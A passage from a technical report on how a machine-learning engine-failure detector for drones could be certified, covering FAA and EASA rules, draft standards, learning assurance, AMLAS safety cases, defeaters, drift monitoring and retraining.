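The fourth route, Part 108, doesn't exist yet. It would replace case-by-case permission for flights beyond visual line of sight with standing rules. The FAA published its proposal on 7 August 2025. According to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026), the final rule entered White House review on 10 July 2026 and was still there on 3 December, four days before the deadline set by Congress.

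According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the proposal would not require a traditional airworthiness certificate for drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms). The manufacturer would test the aircraft against industry consensus standards, and the FAA would accept the result. Lower-risk operators would need a permit, and higher-risk operators would need a certificate, which requires a safety management system. A learned failsafe would have to meet the standards the FAA accepts, so a builder can't know what evidence is required until those standards are settled.

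The proposed reporting duties could matter as much to a builder as the approval process. Operators would report each drone's flight hours and every unplanned or precautionary landing. If a detector causes one unneeded landing per 100 flight hours, an operator with ten drones, each flying two hours a day, would report one every five days. Reports from many operators could also provide a count of forced landings together with the hours flown, which the published engine-failure figures lack.

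### Why conventional assurance fits a learned model poorly

For certified aircraft, engineers work mainly from three documents. ARP4754B covers the development of systems, ARP4761A covers safety assessment, and DO-178C covers software. The safety assessment identifies what could go wrong and how bad it would be, the system process uses those findings to assign a development assurance level from A to E, and the software process produces evidence to match that level. DO-178C requires developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement.

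Tracing each requirement to code works well for the gate described earlier, which allows a glide only if the drone is above 40 metres, a field is within reach and the pilot hasn't cancelled. A reviewer can point to the line that checks each condition. No line of code in a neural network implements the requirement "flag an engine stop within 6.5 seconds". The autoencoder has about 200,000 weights, and all of them contribute to every score. Retraining it from a different random start will change nearly every weight, but the network may behave almost the same.

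Structural coverage, DO-178C's check on whether the tests exercise the code, has a similar problem. At level C, tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also produce both outcomes of every decision, and at level A they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. Four tests achieve this for the gate, one with all three conditions met and three with a different condition failing each time. These tests would miss few defects in the gate's logic.

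The code that runs the autoencoder is a short loop that multiplies, adds and sets negative results to zero. A single window of flight data executes every statement and will almost certainly take the loop's one decision, whether to zero a result, both ways, so the test reaches 100 percent coverage. But the 200 units in the two layers next to the bottleneck can be on or off in up to 2²⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁶⁰, and the test has tried only one. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, identifies the same gap, noting that a machine develops the low-level design and that nobody can trace that design directly to what the function needs.

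Much of the conventional process still applies. The hazard analysis doesn't depend on how the detector works. DO-178C also fits the code that prepares the data, runs the network, applies the persistence rule and latches the alarm, because people wrote that code from requirements. It fits the verified gate and the airspeed backup for the same reason.

ARP4754B also offers a way to lower the level required of the learned part. If a catastrophic event requires two independent parts to go wrong together, the designer may develop one to level A and the other to level B or C. A false parachute release could qualify if it requires both a wrong request from the detector and a wrong decision by the gate. The detector would then need level C, as long as the two don't share a sensor, a power supply or a design error that could defeat both.

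### Guidance, proposals and law

No final European aviation rule yet specifies what evidence a learned detector needs. The documents that builders consult differ in legal weight, and a claim of "EASA compliance" in a sales brochure may refer to any of them.

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| EU drone regulation 2019/947 | In force | Law |
| SORA 2.5, as adopted by EASA | In use since 2025 | One accepted way to comply with the law |
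| EU AI Act | In force, with duties starting in phases | Law, but it reaches aircraft through aviation rules |
| Concept Paper Issue 2 | Published March 2024 | Guidance |
| Concept Paper Issue 3 | Proposed June 2026, comments closed in August | Draft guidance |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed November 2025, comments closed in March 2026 | Proposed specifications |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | Future industry standard |
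| Part 108 | Under White House review | Proposed U.S. rule |

In the foreword to Issue 2, EASA describes the concept paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. The paper can still affect certification projects, because EASA may refer to it in a Certification Review Item, a document that records how an applicant will settle an open question. EASA was already applying its first two concept papers this way in 2023, through special conditions for individual projects.

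The EU's AI Act will affect drone builders through aviation rules rather than directly. According to an EASA (2026) paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future aviation rules on AI safety components must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These requirements cover risk management, data, records, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

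EASA's first step towards those rules is NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that it presents as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The notice is deliberately general, and a second proposal will adapt it to particular fields of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the second proposal would follow in 2026. In September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA had not yet published its responses to comments on the first. EASA expects the rulemaking to affect drone manufacturers and operators, among others, according to the terms of reference.

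### Where the three uses fall on EASA's levels

EASA classifies AI systems by how much they leave to a person. Level 0 is automated gathering and analysis of information, with no direct user and no link to a decision. At Level 1 the system assists a person who decides. At Level 2 it decides or acts automatically while a person oversees it, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of proposed Issue 3, Level 3 is split into 3A, where a person watches from a distance and can step in when alerted, and 3B, where there is no such supervision.

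Applied to the detector, these definitions suggest the following.

| Use | Likely level | Within NPA 2025-07 |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer reviews the flagged flights after landing | 1 | Yes |
| A warning appears on the pilot's screen | 1 | Yes |
| The software proposes a glide and the pilot must accept it | 1 | Yes |
| The glide starts automatically, and a pilot who is watching can cancel it | 2 | Yes |
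| The glide starts automatically, and an alert calls a pilot who was not watching | 3A | No |
| The drone glides or opens its parachute with no pilot involved | 3B | No |

NPA 2025-07 covers only Levels 1 and 2, so it does not cover an automatic failsafe that acts without pilot oversight. The draft of Issue 3 is the only EASA document that addresses such a system. On releasing the draft, EASA (2026) described Level 3 as opening the way to operations in which the person is remote or absent.

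The border between Levels 2 and 3 is hard to place for this drone. In the earlier example, the pilot had 4.2 seconds to cancel the glide, which a designer could call oversight and use to claim Level 2. But EASA suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions, and warns that placing a person "in the loop" isn't enough. A pilot who supervises six drones probably can't fill that role in 4.2 seconds. A lost radio link removes the pilot, so a system at Level 2 for most of the flight would be at Level 3 during the outage. The designer would be wise to argue for Level 3 from the start.

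Putting a conventional gate between the detector and the parachute is better evidence of safety than of a level below Level 3. The learned part no longer triggers the parachute directly, but the complete system still acts on a learned output without a person. The gate may still receive credit under proposed Issue 3, which according to mefby allows "delegated oversight", where an independent system takes over the human supervisor's job. A run-time monitor of the kind ASTM describes looks like a candidate for that role.

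A maintenance detector that runs as an engineer's analysis program may count as a tool and not as part of the aircraft. EASA proposes that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. The detector could fall under this exception if mechanics carry out every scheduled inspection regardless of what it reports. Once the operator skips an inspection because the detector raised no alarm, the operator is relying on the detector, which should then be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

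### Learning assurance applied to the engine-failure detector

EASA addresses the traceability problem with learning assurance, which shifts much of the required evidence from the code to the data and the training process. Conventional development follows a V shape, with requirements going down one side and verification coming up the other. Learning assurance adds a second V, making a W. The first V covers the data, the training and the trained model. The second covers the version that runs on the aircraft, which can fail verification even if the trained model passed.

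The builder first states the detector's intended function, which for the example drone might be "Detect a complete loss of thrust in climb or cruise and request a glide within 6.5 seconds." The builder should also list the failures the detector is not meant to catch, such as partial power loss or a blocked airspeed tube. Without this list, an operator might assume that the aircraft is healthy whenever the detector raises no alarm. EASA suggests that authorities ask about both the intended function and the exclusions at an early stage.

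The next item is the operational domain, which EASA describes at two levels. The domain of the whole system uses terms an operator understands, such as the wind and payload limits set earlier for the example drone. The domain of the model, called the operational design domain, uses terms the software can check. For this detector it might be airspeed between 14 and 28 metres per second, bank angles up to 35 degrees, and no gap in the data longer than half a second. The two domains have to agree, because if a gust within the wind limit can push the airspeed to 30 metres per second, the model will receive inputs it wasn't designed for on a flight the operator considers normal.

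mefby reports that EASA treats the pair as a stand-in for traceability. Engineers can't link an output to a requirement, but they can show that it occurred under conditions the design covers. The substitute is much weaker. Tracing a line of code explains why the software acted, whereas a declared domain establishes only that somebody planned and tested for similar conditions.

EASA names correctness, completeness and representativeness as concerns for the data. The last two can conflict. If an operator spends 95 percent of its flying time in unloaded cruise, a dataset with the same proportions is representative, but it can still be incomplete because it may not contain any engine failures in a loaded climb. Adding 50 such failures would fill the gap but make the data less representative, so the builder needs to reweight the results or keep a separate test set with realistic proportions. The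 record should also show who labelled the onset of each failure, how a second person checked the labels, and how the team prevented later changes to the files.

The builder needs to write a training plan before training starts, covering the model type, the settings to try, the stopping rule and the measure for choosing the best model. EASA also lists the trade-off between bias and variance among the problems to manage. A biased model is too simple and makes the same mistakes however often it is trained. A model with high variance behaves differently after small changes to the training data. To check for variance, the builder can train the detector ten times on different selections of flights and test each version on the same held-out failures. If the versions catch anywhere from 90 to 99 percent of those failures, the best version's score is partly luck.

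Verifying the trained model involves checking its performance on new flights, as described in the section on testing, and its robustness, or steady behaviour under small disturbances. The tester should choose disturbances that could affect the particular design. A constant airspeed error cancels out in a forecaster that starts each prediction from the last reading, so a test with only that error would reveal little about robustness. A half-second delay in the airspeed channel would not cancel out, because the network would receive new throttle commands with old speeds. EASA points to MLEAP, a research project on machine-learning approval that studied practical methods for measuring generalisation, data completeness and robustness.

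The second V starts when the builder moves the model to the drone's computer. To save memory and time, builders often round each weight from a 32-bit number to an 8-bit one. Suppose the rounding raises normal scores by 0.3. In the earlier threshold example, with an exponential tail and a scale of 0.5, false alarms would increase by a factor of e^(0.3/0.5), or about 1.8, even without retraining. The builder therefore has to rerun the test flights on the target computer, compare the scores window by window, and check the processing time.

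As an explanation, the pilot needs a short alert like the ones described earlier. Engineers and accident investigators need enough detail to reconstruct the decision later, so for every alarm the drone should store the model version, the input window, the score, the threshold and the gate's response.

EASA also expects monitoring after approval, and suggests that authorities ask how an operator would notice declining performance, drifting data, misuse or a cyberattack. For the builder, this means recording the detector's scores from normal flights as well as its alarms, because a slowly aging sensor could raise the typical score for months before the first false alarm.

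### The draft standard and the designs it leaves out

The concept papers set objectives, and ED-324/ARP6983 is meant to give industry an agreed way to meet them. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has worked on AI standards since 2019. In August 2025, the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026, and a target of June 2027 for the supporting information and worked examples.

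The first issue of the standard will cover crewed and uncrewed aircraft. According to a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, it applies only to supervised models that stop learning before they enter service, and only up to development assurance level C. An applicant can't use it if the hazard analysis calls for level A or B. The presentation was based on a draft, so the details may have changed since.

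| Design | How it learns | Covered by the first issue |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on labelled faults, such as LightGBM | Supervised, then fixed | Yes, up to level C |
| Network that forecasts the next readings | Recorded readings serve as targets, then fixed | Arguable |
| Autoencoder or diffusion model trained on normal flight | No fault labels, then fixed | Probably not |
| Linear model refitted in flight | Keeps learning | No |

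These limits suit drone health monitoring badly. The standard fits classifiers best, but classifiers need labelled failures, which are scarce. It probably excludes designs that need only data from normal flights. It also excludes learning in flight, which rules out the linear detector that Keipour and colleagues tested. An applicant might present that detector as an ordinary estimation algorithm, since people wrote every step of it and a Kalman filter also updates itself in flight. It is uncertain whether an authority would agree.

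EASA's proposal is broader. It includes both supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025). A builder using an autoencoder could therefore come under EASA's specifications but have no industry standard for showing compliance, and would have to agree a method with the authority.

The committee's view also limits retraining. It treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Known defects can remain if the applicant documents them in open problem reports. For example, a builder might report that the detector raises false alarms in steep turns and have the operator limit bank angles until the next version. But the builder could not quietly retrain the model on last month's flights and upload it to the fleet.

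The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance similarly distinguishes learned systems, which stay fixed in service, from learning systems, which change. Its approach is to start with low-risk uses and build on industry standards. It is a plan for the agency's own work, so an applicant can't demonstrate compliance with it. The committee presented the draft standard at an FAA technical meeting in August 2025, and a published version would be an obvious candidate for the agency to recognise.

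### Precedents and objections

Builders would like to point to a similar system that an authority has already approved. EASA has come closest to approving one, with Level 1 systems. In October 2024 its AI programme manager said the agency's framework would allow a first certification of a Level 1 system in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). EASA's September 2026 overview describes AI in aircrew assistance, drone operations and predictive maintenance as "being explored". Its list of recent results contains guidance, research and proposals, but no certified product.

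Issue 2 of the concept paper includes worked cases. EASA partly applied its guidelines to a visual landing system from the Swiss company Daedalean, an automatic taxiing system studied with Boeing, and a model for planning corrosion inspections from an aircraft's usage. The corrosion model is the closest to a maintenance detector. EASA used these cases to test the guidelines, not to approve the products. Even a certified Level 1 assistant would be a weak precedent for a parachute release, because a pilot can catch the assistant's errors before they cause harm.

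Both European efforts have drawn many comments. SAE's first ballot on ED-324 produced about 1,800, and a second ballot was planned for March 2026. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the training company CAE responded broadly favourably to NPA 2025-07, noting that it sets general requirements and leaves each sector's existing rules unchanged. Because the requirements are general, drone builders will have no specific criteria until the second proposal. EASA has not yet replied to the comments, so the published text is a poor guide to the final wording.

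When EASA adopted SORA 2.5, it removed JARUS's detailed cybersecurity requirements because it judged them out of proportion to the risk. It still recommends a vulnerability assessment above SAIL III. However, EASA largely kept its position on the numerical limits for SAIL V and VI when commenters called them arbitrary.

Another long-standing complaint is that certification accounts for the harm a system may do when it fails but not for the accidents it prevents. According to mefby, proposed Issue 3 addresses this with a "net safety benefit". If an applicant shows that a system makes operations safer overall, an EASA board could lower the required assurance level by one step. For an engine-failure detector, a step from B to C would bring a supervised design within the scope of ED-324. This reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, so it might not help with a false parachute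 release at SAIL V or VI.

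## Building the safety case and keeping it valid in service

A safety case is needed to connect test results, a hazard analysis and design records into an argument that a detector is safe enough to use. It starts with a claim about the aircraft, divides that claim into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each of the smallest. A reviewer who doubts the conclusion can then look for the step that fails.

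Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard set of boxes and arrows. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation. Denney and Pai describe the notation's six elements in *Argument-Based Airworthiness Assurance of Small UAS*.

| Element | What it contains | Example for the engine-failure detector |
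|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim to support | The detector misses at most 4% of engine stops |
| Strategy | A way of dividing the claim | Argue separately for climb and cruise |
| Context | The conditions in which the claim applies | One airframe, one software version, winds up to 10 metres per second |
| Assumption | A statement that the argument leaves unproved | The engine fails about once per 1,000 hours |
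| Justification | The reason for a claim or strategy | A climb leaves the least height for a glide |
| Solution | A piece of evidence | The log of 74 engine stops in cruise |

A filled arrow means "is supported by", and a hollow one means "in the context of". A diamond marks a claim that nobody has supported yet. Reviewers should look hardest at the assumptions. If the engine in this example really fails once per 100 hours, the drone will have ten times as many unhandled failures as allowed, even if the detector meets its own limit.

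### What published drone cases rely on

Denney and Pai apply the notation to an uncrewed helicopter of up to 1,000 pounds (about 450 kilograms). One entry in their hazard log is a loss of control near the edge of the permitted flying area. The controls include a geofence (a virtual boundary), automatic flight termination and autorotation, in which air flowing up through the rotors keeps them turning after a power failure. These controls lower the likelihood rating for leaving the area from B to E, while the severity stays at 2. The log requires that the blades change pitch fast enough to enter autorotation. The fixed-wing drone's detector needs a similar time limit.

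*Making a Risk Informed Safety Case for Small Unmanned Aircraft System Operations* (Clothier, Denney and Pai, 2022) draws on two real operations, a series of NASA trials of drone traffic management and a ScanEagle drone's inspection of gas wells and pipelines in Queensland, beyond the pilot's sight. The method begins with a bow-tie diagram, which has a dangerous event in the middle, its causes on the left, its consequences on the right, and barriers that block the paths between them. For the example drone, the event would be a loss of thrust in flight. Engine maintenance would be a barrier on the left, and the detector, the glide and a route over farmland would be barriers on the right. A structured argument then gives the reasons to believe that each barrier works.

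Other published cases cover different functions. Denney, Pai and colleagues, in *Assuring Ground-Based Detect and Avoid for UAS Operations*, describe Arctic flights that used a ground radar instead of a pilot's eyesight to avoid other aircraft. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) presents part of a case for ArduCopter, the multirotor version of ArduPilot. Its top claims concern intent (the specification describes what is needed), correctness (the system meets the specification) and innocuity (nothing else in the system does unacceptable harm). Innocuity matters for a health monitor because a detector could find every engine failure and still endanger the drone by overloading its computer.

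These cases rely mainly on conventional controls such as boundaries, radar and operating procedures. They are useful examples of how to argue for the safety of the aircraft and its route, but they offer little help with the data and training behind a learned detector.

### AMLAS, a method for learned components

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) fills that gap with a six-stage method developed at the University of York.

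1. Scoping: engineers assign some of the aircraft's safety requirements to the learned component, allowing for backups and human help.
2. Requirements: they translate these into measurable limits for the model, always including performance and robustness.
3. Data: they specify how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be, then collect separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
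4. Learning: developers train candidate models, record their choices and test the candidates on the internal set.
5. Verification: people independent of the developers test the chosen model on data the developers haven't seen.
6. Deployment: engineers install the model, test the whole system and monitor it in use.

Each stage ends with an argument pattern, which is a GSN diagram with blanks for the builder to fill in. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) lists 34 pieces of evidence that the process produces, and works through a full safety case for a machine-learning pedestrian detector. The detector triggers a car's emergency brake, so this case is closer to an automatic failsafe than the drone cases are.

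Under AMLAS, the verification team looks for realistic ways to make the model fail. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025) that the resulting data will contain a higher proportion of difficult cases than normal operation. A claim about the miss rate in service therefore needs the separate test set described earlier, in which cases appear in realistic proportions.

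AMLAS was designed mainly for supervised models that stop learning before use. The builder of a detector trained only on normal flights can follow most of its stages, but has to adapt the data requirements and still needs labelled failures for verification. AMLAS also covers only the learned component, so its inputs have to come from the safety case for the whole aircraft. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) addresses that link by breaking a safety target for a whole system into targets for its learned parts.

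### A worked case for an automatic glide

Suppose the example drone flies over farmland between 40 and 120 metres, in winds up to 10 metres per second, with its landing sites stored before take-off. A learned detector monitors for a complete loss of thrust. When it raises an alarm, the verified gate described earlier determines whether a glide may start. The gate blocks glides during the first 40 metres of the climb, so that phase needs a separate safety argument, such as one based on a clear area beyond the launch point.

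Two conventional functions support the detector. The airspeed backup described earlier lowers the nose and plans a glide if the drone slows to 15 metres per second. A power check briefly opens the throttle five seconds into any glide, and cancels the glide if the motor draws its normal current and the aircraft climbs. A drone that began its glide at 40 metres would still have 30 metres of height, enough to climb away.

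The top claim is that, in these conditions, at most 1 percent of engine failures go unhandled and the detector causes at most one unneeded landing per 10,000 flight hours. The designer divides the 1 percent into three parts:

- 0.5 percent for glides that end badly
- 0.4 percent for failures that neither the detector nor the backup catches in time
- 0.1 percent for real emergencies in which the power check wrongly cancels the glide

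If the detector misses at most 4 percent of failures, the backup misses at most 5 percent, and causes that defeat both account for another 0.2 percent, then

0.04 × 0.05 + 0.002 = 0.004, or 0.4 percent.

The detector may raise one false alarm per 1,000 hours if the power check cancels nine in ten of the resulting glides. The table lists the sub-claims. The test sizes give 95 percent confidence, calculated as in the section on testing.

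| Sub-claim | Evidence | Number that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements: meeting the limits makes the top claim true | Fault tree, outside review, and glides that start at the last permitted moment | No bad ending in 598 glides from random points on the routes |
| Data: the flights cover the stated conditions | Engine stops in climb and cruise, light and strong wind, with and without payload | 74 unseen engine stops in each of the eight combinations, with the onset known to 0.2 seconds |
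| Model: it misses few failures, even with degraded data | Independent test, repeated with airspeed data half a second late | No miss in the 74 stops, or one in 117, in every combination |
| Alarm logic: the gate and power check act correctly | Tests of every condition, and deliberate false glides on a healthy drone | 29 of 29 false glides cancelled, and at most 0.1% of real ones |
| Integration: the whole chain is fast enough on the aircraft | Replay on the flight computer with an overloaded processor and missing data | At most 6.5 seconds from loss of thrust to the glide request |
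| Operation: false alarms are rare and stay rare | Silent trial on normal flights, then monitoring | No false alarm in 3,000 hours with the final software |

Collecting the required data is feasible. At the pace of the ALFA flights, 74 stops in each of eight combinations would take about 34 hours of flying, and 117 in each would take about 54 hours. Ideally, the flights would be spread over many days.

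Flight tests alone can't support every number. Showing that the power check wrongly cancels at most 0.1 percent of real glides would take about 3,000 glides. The designer can instead estimate the rate from the two conditions. If rising air makes a powerless drone climb in one glide in 20, and the current sensor wrongly indicates a working motor in one failure in 50, both happen in one failure in 1,000, but only if the two errors are independent.

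The 0.2 percent for shared causes is even harder to prove by testing. It would take 1,497 engine stops in which the detector and backup never both missed, and those stops would have to include the battery and sensor faults most likely to defeat both. This part of the case therefore depends on an analysis of the design, and the backup reduces the test flying needed only if that analysis is right.

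### Testing the case with defeaters

A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false even though its evidence looks good. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that a drone's battery has enough charge for the flight, "unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated". It sorts defeaters into seven categories, including logical fallacies, changes in operating conditions and invalid evidence. The sample was small, with six safety arguments from ten papers, so the categories are a starting point for finding defeaters, not a complete list.

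The most serious defeater for the glide case is that real engine failures may differ from the software-commanded stops in the data. The motor-stand tests described earlier can address this for known faults. For unknown faults, the airspeed backup is more useful than more training data, because a drone that holds altitude without engine power loses airspeed regardless of why the engine stopped. If 5 percent of real failures were of a kind the detector always missed, they would go unhandled only if the backup missed them too. But the detector would still exceed its 4 percent limit, and only service records could reveal that, so this defeater remains partly open.

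The test flights may also be too similar to the training flights. Builders can check for this now by having a separate team fly the verification flights months later, with another aircraft of the same type and at a different site. The developers receive the results but not the recordings. If the detector performs noticeably worse on these flights than on the internal test, the internal score was too high and the safety case should use the lower one.

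A shared cause could make the detector and the backup fail together. Both use the airspeed tube, and both may lose power if the main battery fails. If dirt or water blocked the tube unnoticed on one flight in 500, that alone could use up the 0.2 percent allowance. The designer can power the flight computer from its own battery, compare airspeed with satellite speed early in each flight, and let the backup also act on an unexpected loss of height. The designer can then test these measures on the bench by blocking the tube and disconnecting the main battery. These steps cover only the causes somebody has thought of, which is why *Assurance Cases with AdvoCATE* (2024), a NASA presentation, lists the independence of safety measures among the points a case should argue.

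Simulation can make the detector or the glide look better than it is. Hawkins and colleagues warn that simulators often represent sensor noise poorly, and a simulator with steady wind would make landing sites seem too easy to reach. To check the simulator, the builder can record its predictions for a set of glides and then fly them. If 59 real glides all end safely, the upper bound on the rate of bad endings is 5 percent, ten times the limit in the safety case. The rest of the evidence that the limit is met has to come from the simulator, so close agreement between predicted and measured height loss and touchdown points matters more than the number of safe landings.

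The last defeater is a software change that nobody took into account. Two Amazon MK30 delivery drones crashed in December 2024 after their software registered them as on the ground and their propellers shut off more than 200 feet up. Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes* attributes the crashes to faulty readings from lidar, a laser sensor that measures height. Rain and a software change that had increased the lidar's sensitivity made the problem worse. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB's record for one of the aircraft, gives the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update.

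The older MK27 had a check that might have prevented this. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports that the MK27 also had two metal switches that pressed in on touching the ground, and that two of its three sensors had to agree before the software accepted a landing. The MK30 had no such switches. The redesign would have removed a main part of the argument in a safety case written for the older drone, and the change to the lidar software weakened the part that remained.

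To guard the glide detector against unrecorded changes, the builder calculates a digital fingerprint of the model, thresholds and autopilot software, and the gate refuses requests from any version that doesn't match the safety case. This check doesn't show whether a recorded change is safe, so the team has to repeat the tests that the change could affect.

### How the evidence grows with the detector's authority

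The next table compares the glide case with three other uses. Sole reliance means there is no airspeed backup or power check, so the detector alone has to meet the 0.4 percent limit, and every false alarm leads to a landing.

| Use | Evidence on missed failures | Evidence on false alarms | Other evidence | Can a builder get it now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance review | None, while every scheduled inspection continues | About 300 clean hours, for one false alarm per 100 hours | Records of what mechanics found after each alarm | Yes |
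| Advice to a pilot | 29 engine stops without a miss in each combination, for a 10% limit | About 3,000 clean hours, so that about half the alarms are real | 29 of 29 pilot trials with a response in time | Yes, with a small fleet |
| Automatic glide with backup and power check | 74 stops without a miss in each combination | About 3,000 clean hours | Analysis of shared causes, and tests of the gate and power check | Mostly, but unknown faults and shared causes remain |
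| Sole reliance on the detector | 748 stops without a miss in each combination | About 30,000 clean hours | Proof that test failures match natural ones | Not for a new design |

Pilot advice needs as many clean hours as the automatic glide because the power check blocks most false glides, but the pilot sees every false warning. Removing the backup and power check multiplies the required evidence by about ten. Ten drones that each fly two hours a day would need about four years to collect 30,000 hours, and the software would have to stay unchanged throughout.

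### Running silently before gaining authority

A new detector can accumulate its 3,000 hours by running beside the existing system on normal flights, with its alarms going only to a log, as described in the section on testing. Hawkins and colleagues call this a shadow deployment. If a false alarm occurs, the operator can either plan a longer trial or change the detector and start a new count.

The drones should store the detector's raw inputs as well as its scores. Since a silent detector never changes the flight, engineers can later replay those inputs through a corrected version and count the alarms it would have raised. This can save months, provided nobody used the recordings to train or adjust the new version. A replay can't test what happens after an alarm, because the drone didn't respond to alarms during the recorded flight.

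The operator can then give the detector more authority in steps. Its alarms might first appear on the pilot's screen, then trigger glides over empty fields only, and finally over the full route. Each step can reveal problems that silent running could not, such as a pilot responding slowly to a real warning or the power check disturbing the autopilot. The safety case should state in advance which results permit the next step, because a team eager to finish may otherwise move on after a few good weeks.

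### Detecting drift, and checking repairs

Drift is a gradual change in the aircraft, its sensors or its surroundings that makes old test results less relevant. Counting false alarms reveals drift too slowly. If a fleet flies 600 hours a month and has one false alarm per 1,000 hours, it would average 0.6 false alarms a month, and a doubling to 1.2 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

The ordinary scores contain far more information. Suppose the builder tracks how often they exceed a lower level that 2 percent of normal scores exceed. At 10 scores a second, ten hours of flight should produce about 7,200 scores above that level. With the earlier exponential tail, which had a scale of 0.5, a rise of only 0.1 in all scores would raise the count to about 8,800. It would also raise the false-alarm rate by 22 percent, long before anyone noticed more alarms. Neighbouring scores are similar,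 so the operator should judge the change against the usual variation between healthy flights.

Planned engine stops can reveal when a detector has become less sensitive to failures, which scores from normal flights can't show. If a safety pilot stops the engine at a safe height once every 50 flight hours, a fleet will complete 60 such tests in 3,000 hours. If the detector misses none of these stops, they would put an upper bound of about 5 percent on its current miss rate, independently of the original tests.

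Repairs can change the data suddenly. A new airspeed sensor of the same model may have a different offset, so the drone should make a check flight with the detector silent before the operator restores the detector's authority. A propeller with a different pitch is a bigger change because it alters the speed each throttle setting produces, and its drag after an engine stop may shorten the glide. After fitting one, the builder should recalibrate the thresholds and repeat the engine-stop tests in at least the most difficult combination of conditions.

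*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) reviews standards and draws on expert interviews. It finds that practical guidance for this period is still vague or leaves the process to developers and operators. A builder therefore has to propose the monitoring limits, and the authority has to judge whether they are strict enough.

### Moving the detector to another airframe

A good record on one aircraft may be weak evidence about another. Gohar and colleagues illustrate this fallacy with the argument that a quadcopter will complete a mission because a fixed-wing drone did. The same mistake is possible with two similar planes. The aircraft in the running example has a lift-to-drag ratio of 10, and its detector has 6.5 seconds to act when the only field is 600 metres behind.

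Suppose the new plane produces only eight times as much lift as drag. At 20 metres per second it sinks at 2.5 metres per second instead of 2. From a starting height of 120 metres, the glide back uses 75 metres and the turn uses 20, which leaves 25. Each second of delay uses 5 metres, so the total delay can be at most 5 seconds. Planning takes 3.5 seconds, which leaves 1.5 for the detector. The linear detector that Keipour and colleagues tested took 2.28 seconds on average, so it would usually be too late, even if it worked as well as it did on the old aircraft.

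In *A Family-Based Approach to Safety Cases for Controlled Airspaces*, Hunter, Gohar and colleagues (2025) propose reusing the parts that do carry over by writing one general case with blanks for the vehicle, pilot, mission and weather, which software fills in for each flight. Part of their model alone, with 51 features, allows 288,202 combinations. If a manufacturer gives no information about rain, the default assumption is that the drone can fly only in dry weather.

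A detector's builder could apply the same cautious default by excluding every condition for which there is no evidence from the new airframe. The training procedure, the gate's logic and most of the code tests could then carry over, but the time limit, flight data, thresholds and miss rate would need new evidence. Hunter and colleagues say that deciding when evidence is similar enough to reuse is a key part of their process. Their small case study on pilots and weather doesn't settle how to make that decision for learned components.

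### Retraining, incidents and withdrawal of authority

Retraining is a design change, even if the program code stays the same. Under AMLAS, the deployment stage applies to every update as well as to the first installation. After retraining the glide detector, the team would replay the silent-trial recordings and the engine stops, repeat the timing tests on the flight computer, and run the new version silently for a while. The team would also need some new verification flights, because repeatedly retraining the detector to pass the same 74 stops would turn them into tuning data.

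Operation can also reveal hazards that the original analysis missed. Paterson and colleagues describe a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. Its classification could be correct while the accompanying map marked too little of the tissue. This hazard emerged only during deployment and prompted a review of the hazard analysis. A drone operator might similarly find that a correct alarm leads to a glide that takes the aircraft low across a road. Incident reports should therefore include correct alarms with bad outcomes, along with misses, false alarms and detector outages.

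The case should list the events that reduce the detector to an advisory role. For the example fleet, these could be:

- three false alarms in a month of 600 flight hours, which would happen by chance in about 2 percent of months if the true rate were one per 1,000 hours
- any missed engine failure, planned or natural, until engineers have explained it
- a software fingerprint that doesn't match the safety case
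- an accident or test that shows a cause shared by the detector and its backup

The airspeed backup stays active in all these cases, so the drone keeps some protection. Operators sometimes withdraw a whole service. Daleo reports in *Amazon Temporarily Pauses Drone Delivery Service* that Amazon halted deliveries in Texas and Arizona to upgrade its drones' software after the crashes at its test site. A written limit makes such a decision easier, because nobody has to argue during an investigation about how much evidence is enough.

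### Criticisms of safety cases, and the replies

Critics object that the people who write a safety case want it to succeed, so they may look for evidence that supports each claim and stop when they find it. A search for defeaters is meant to counter this confirmation bias. Gohar and colleagues warn that the search can suffer from the same bias, or be superficial, if it has no clear method or the reviewers lack experience.

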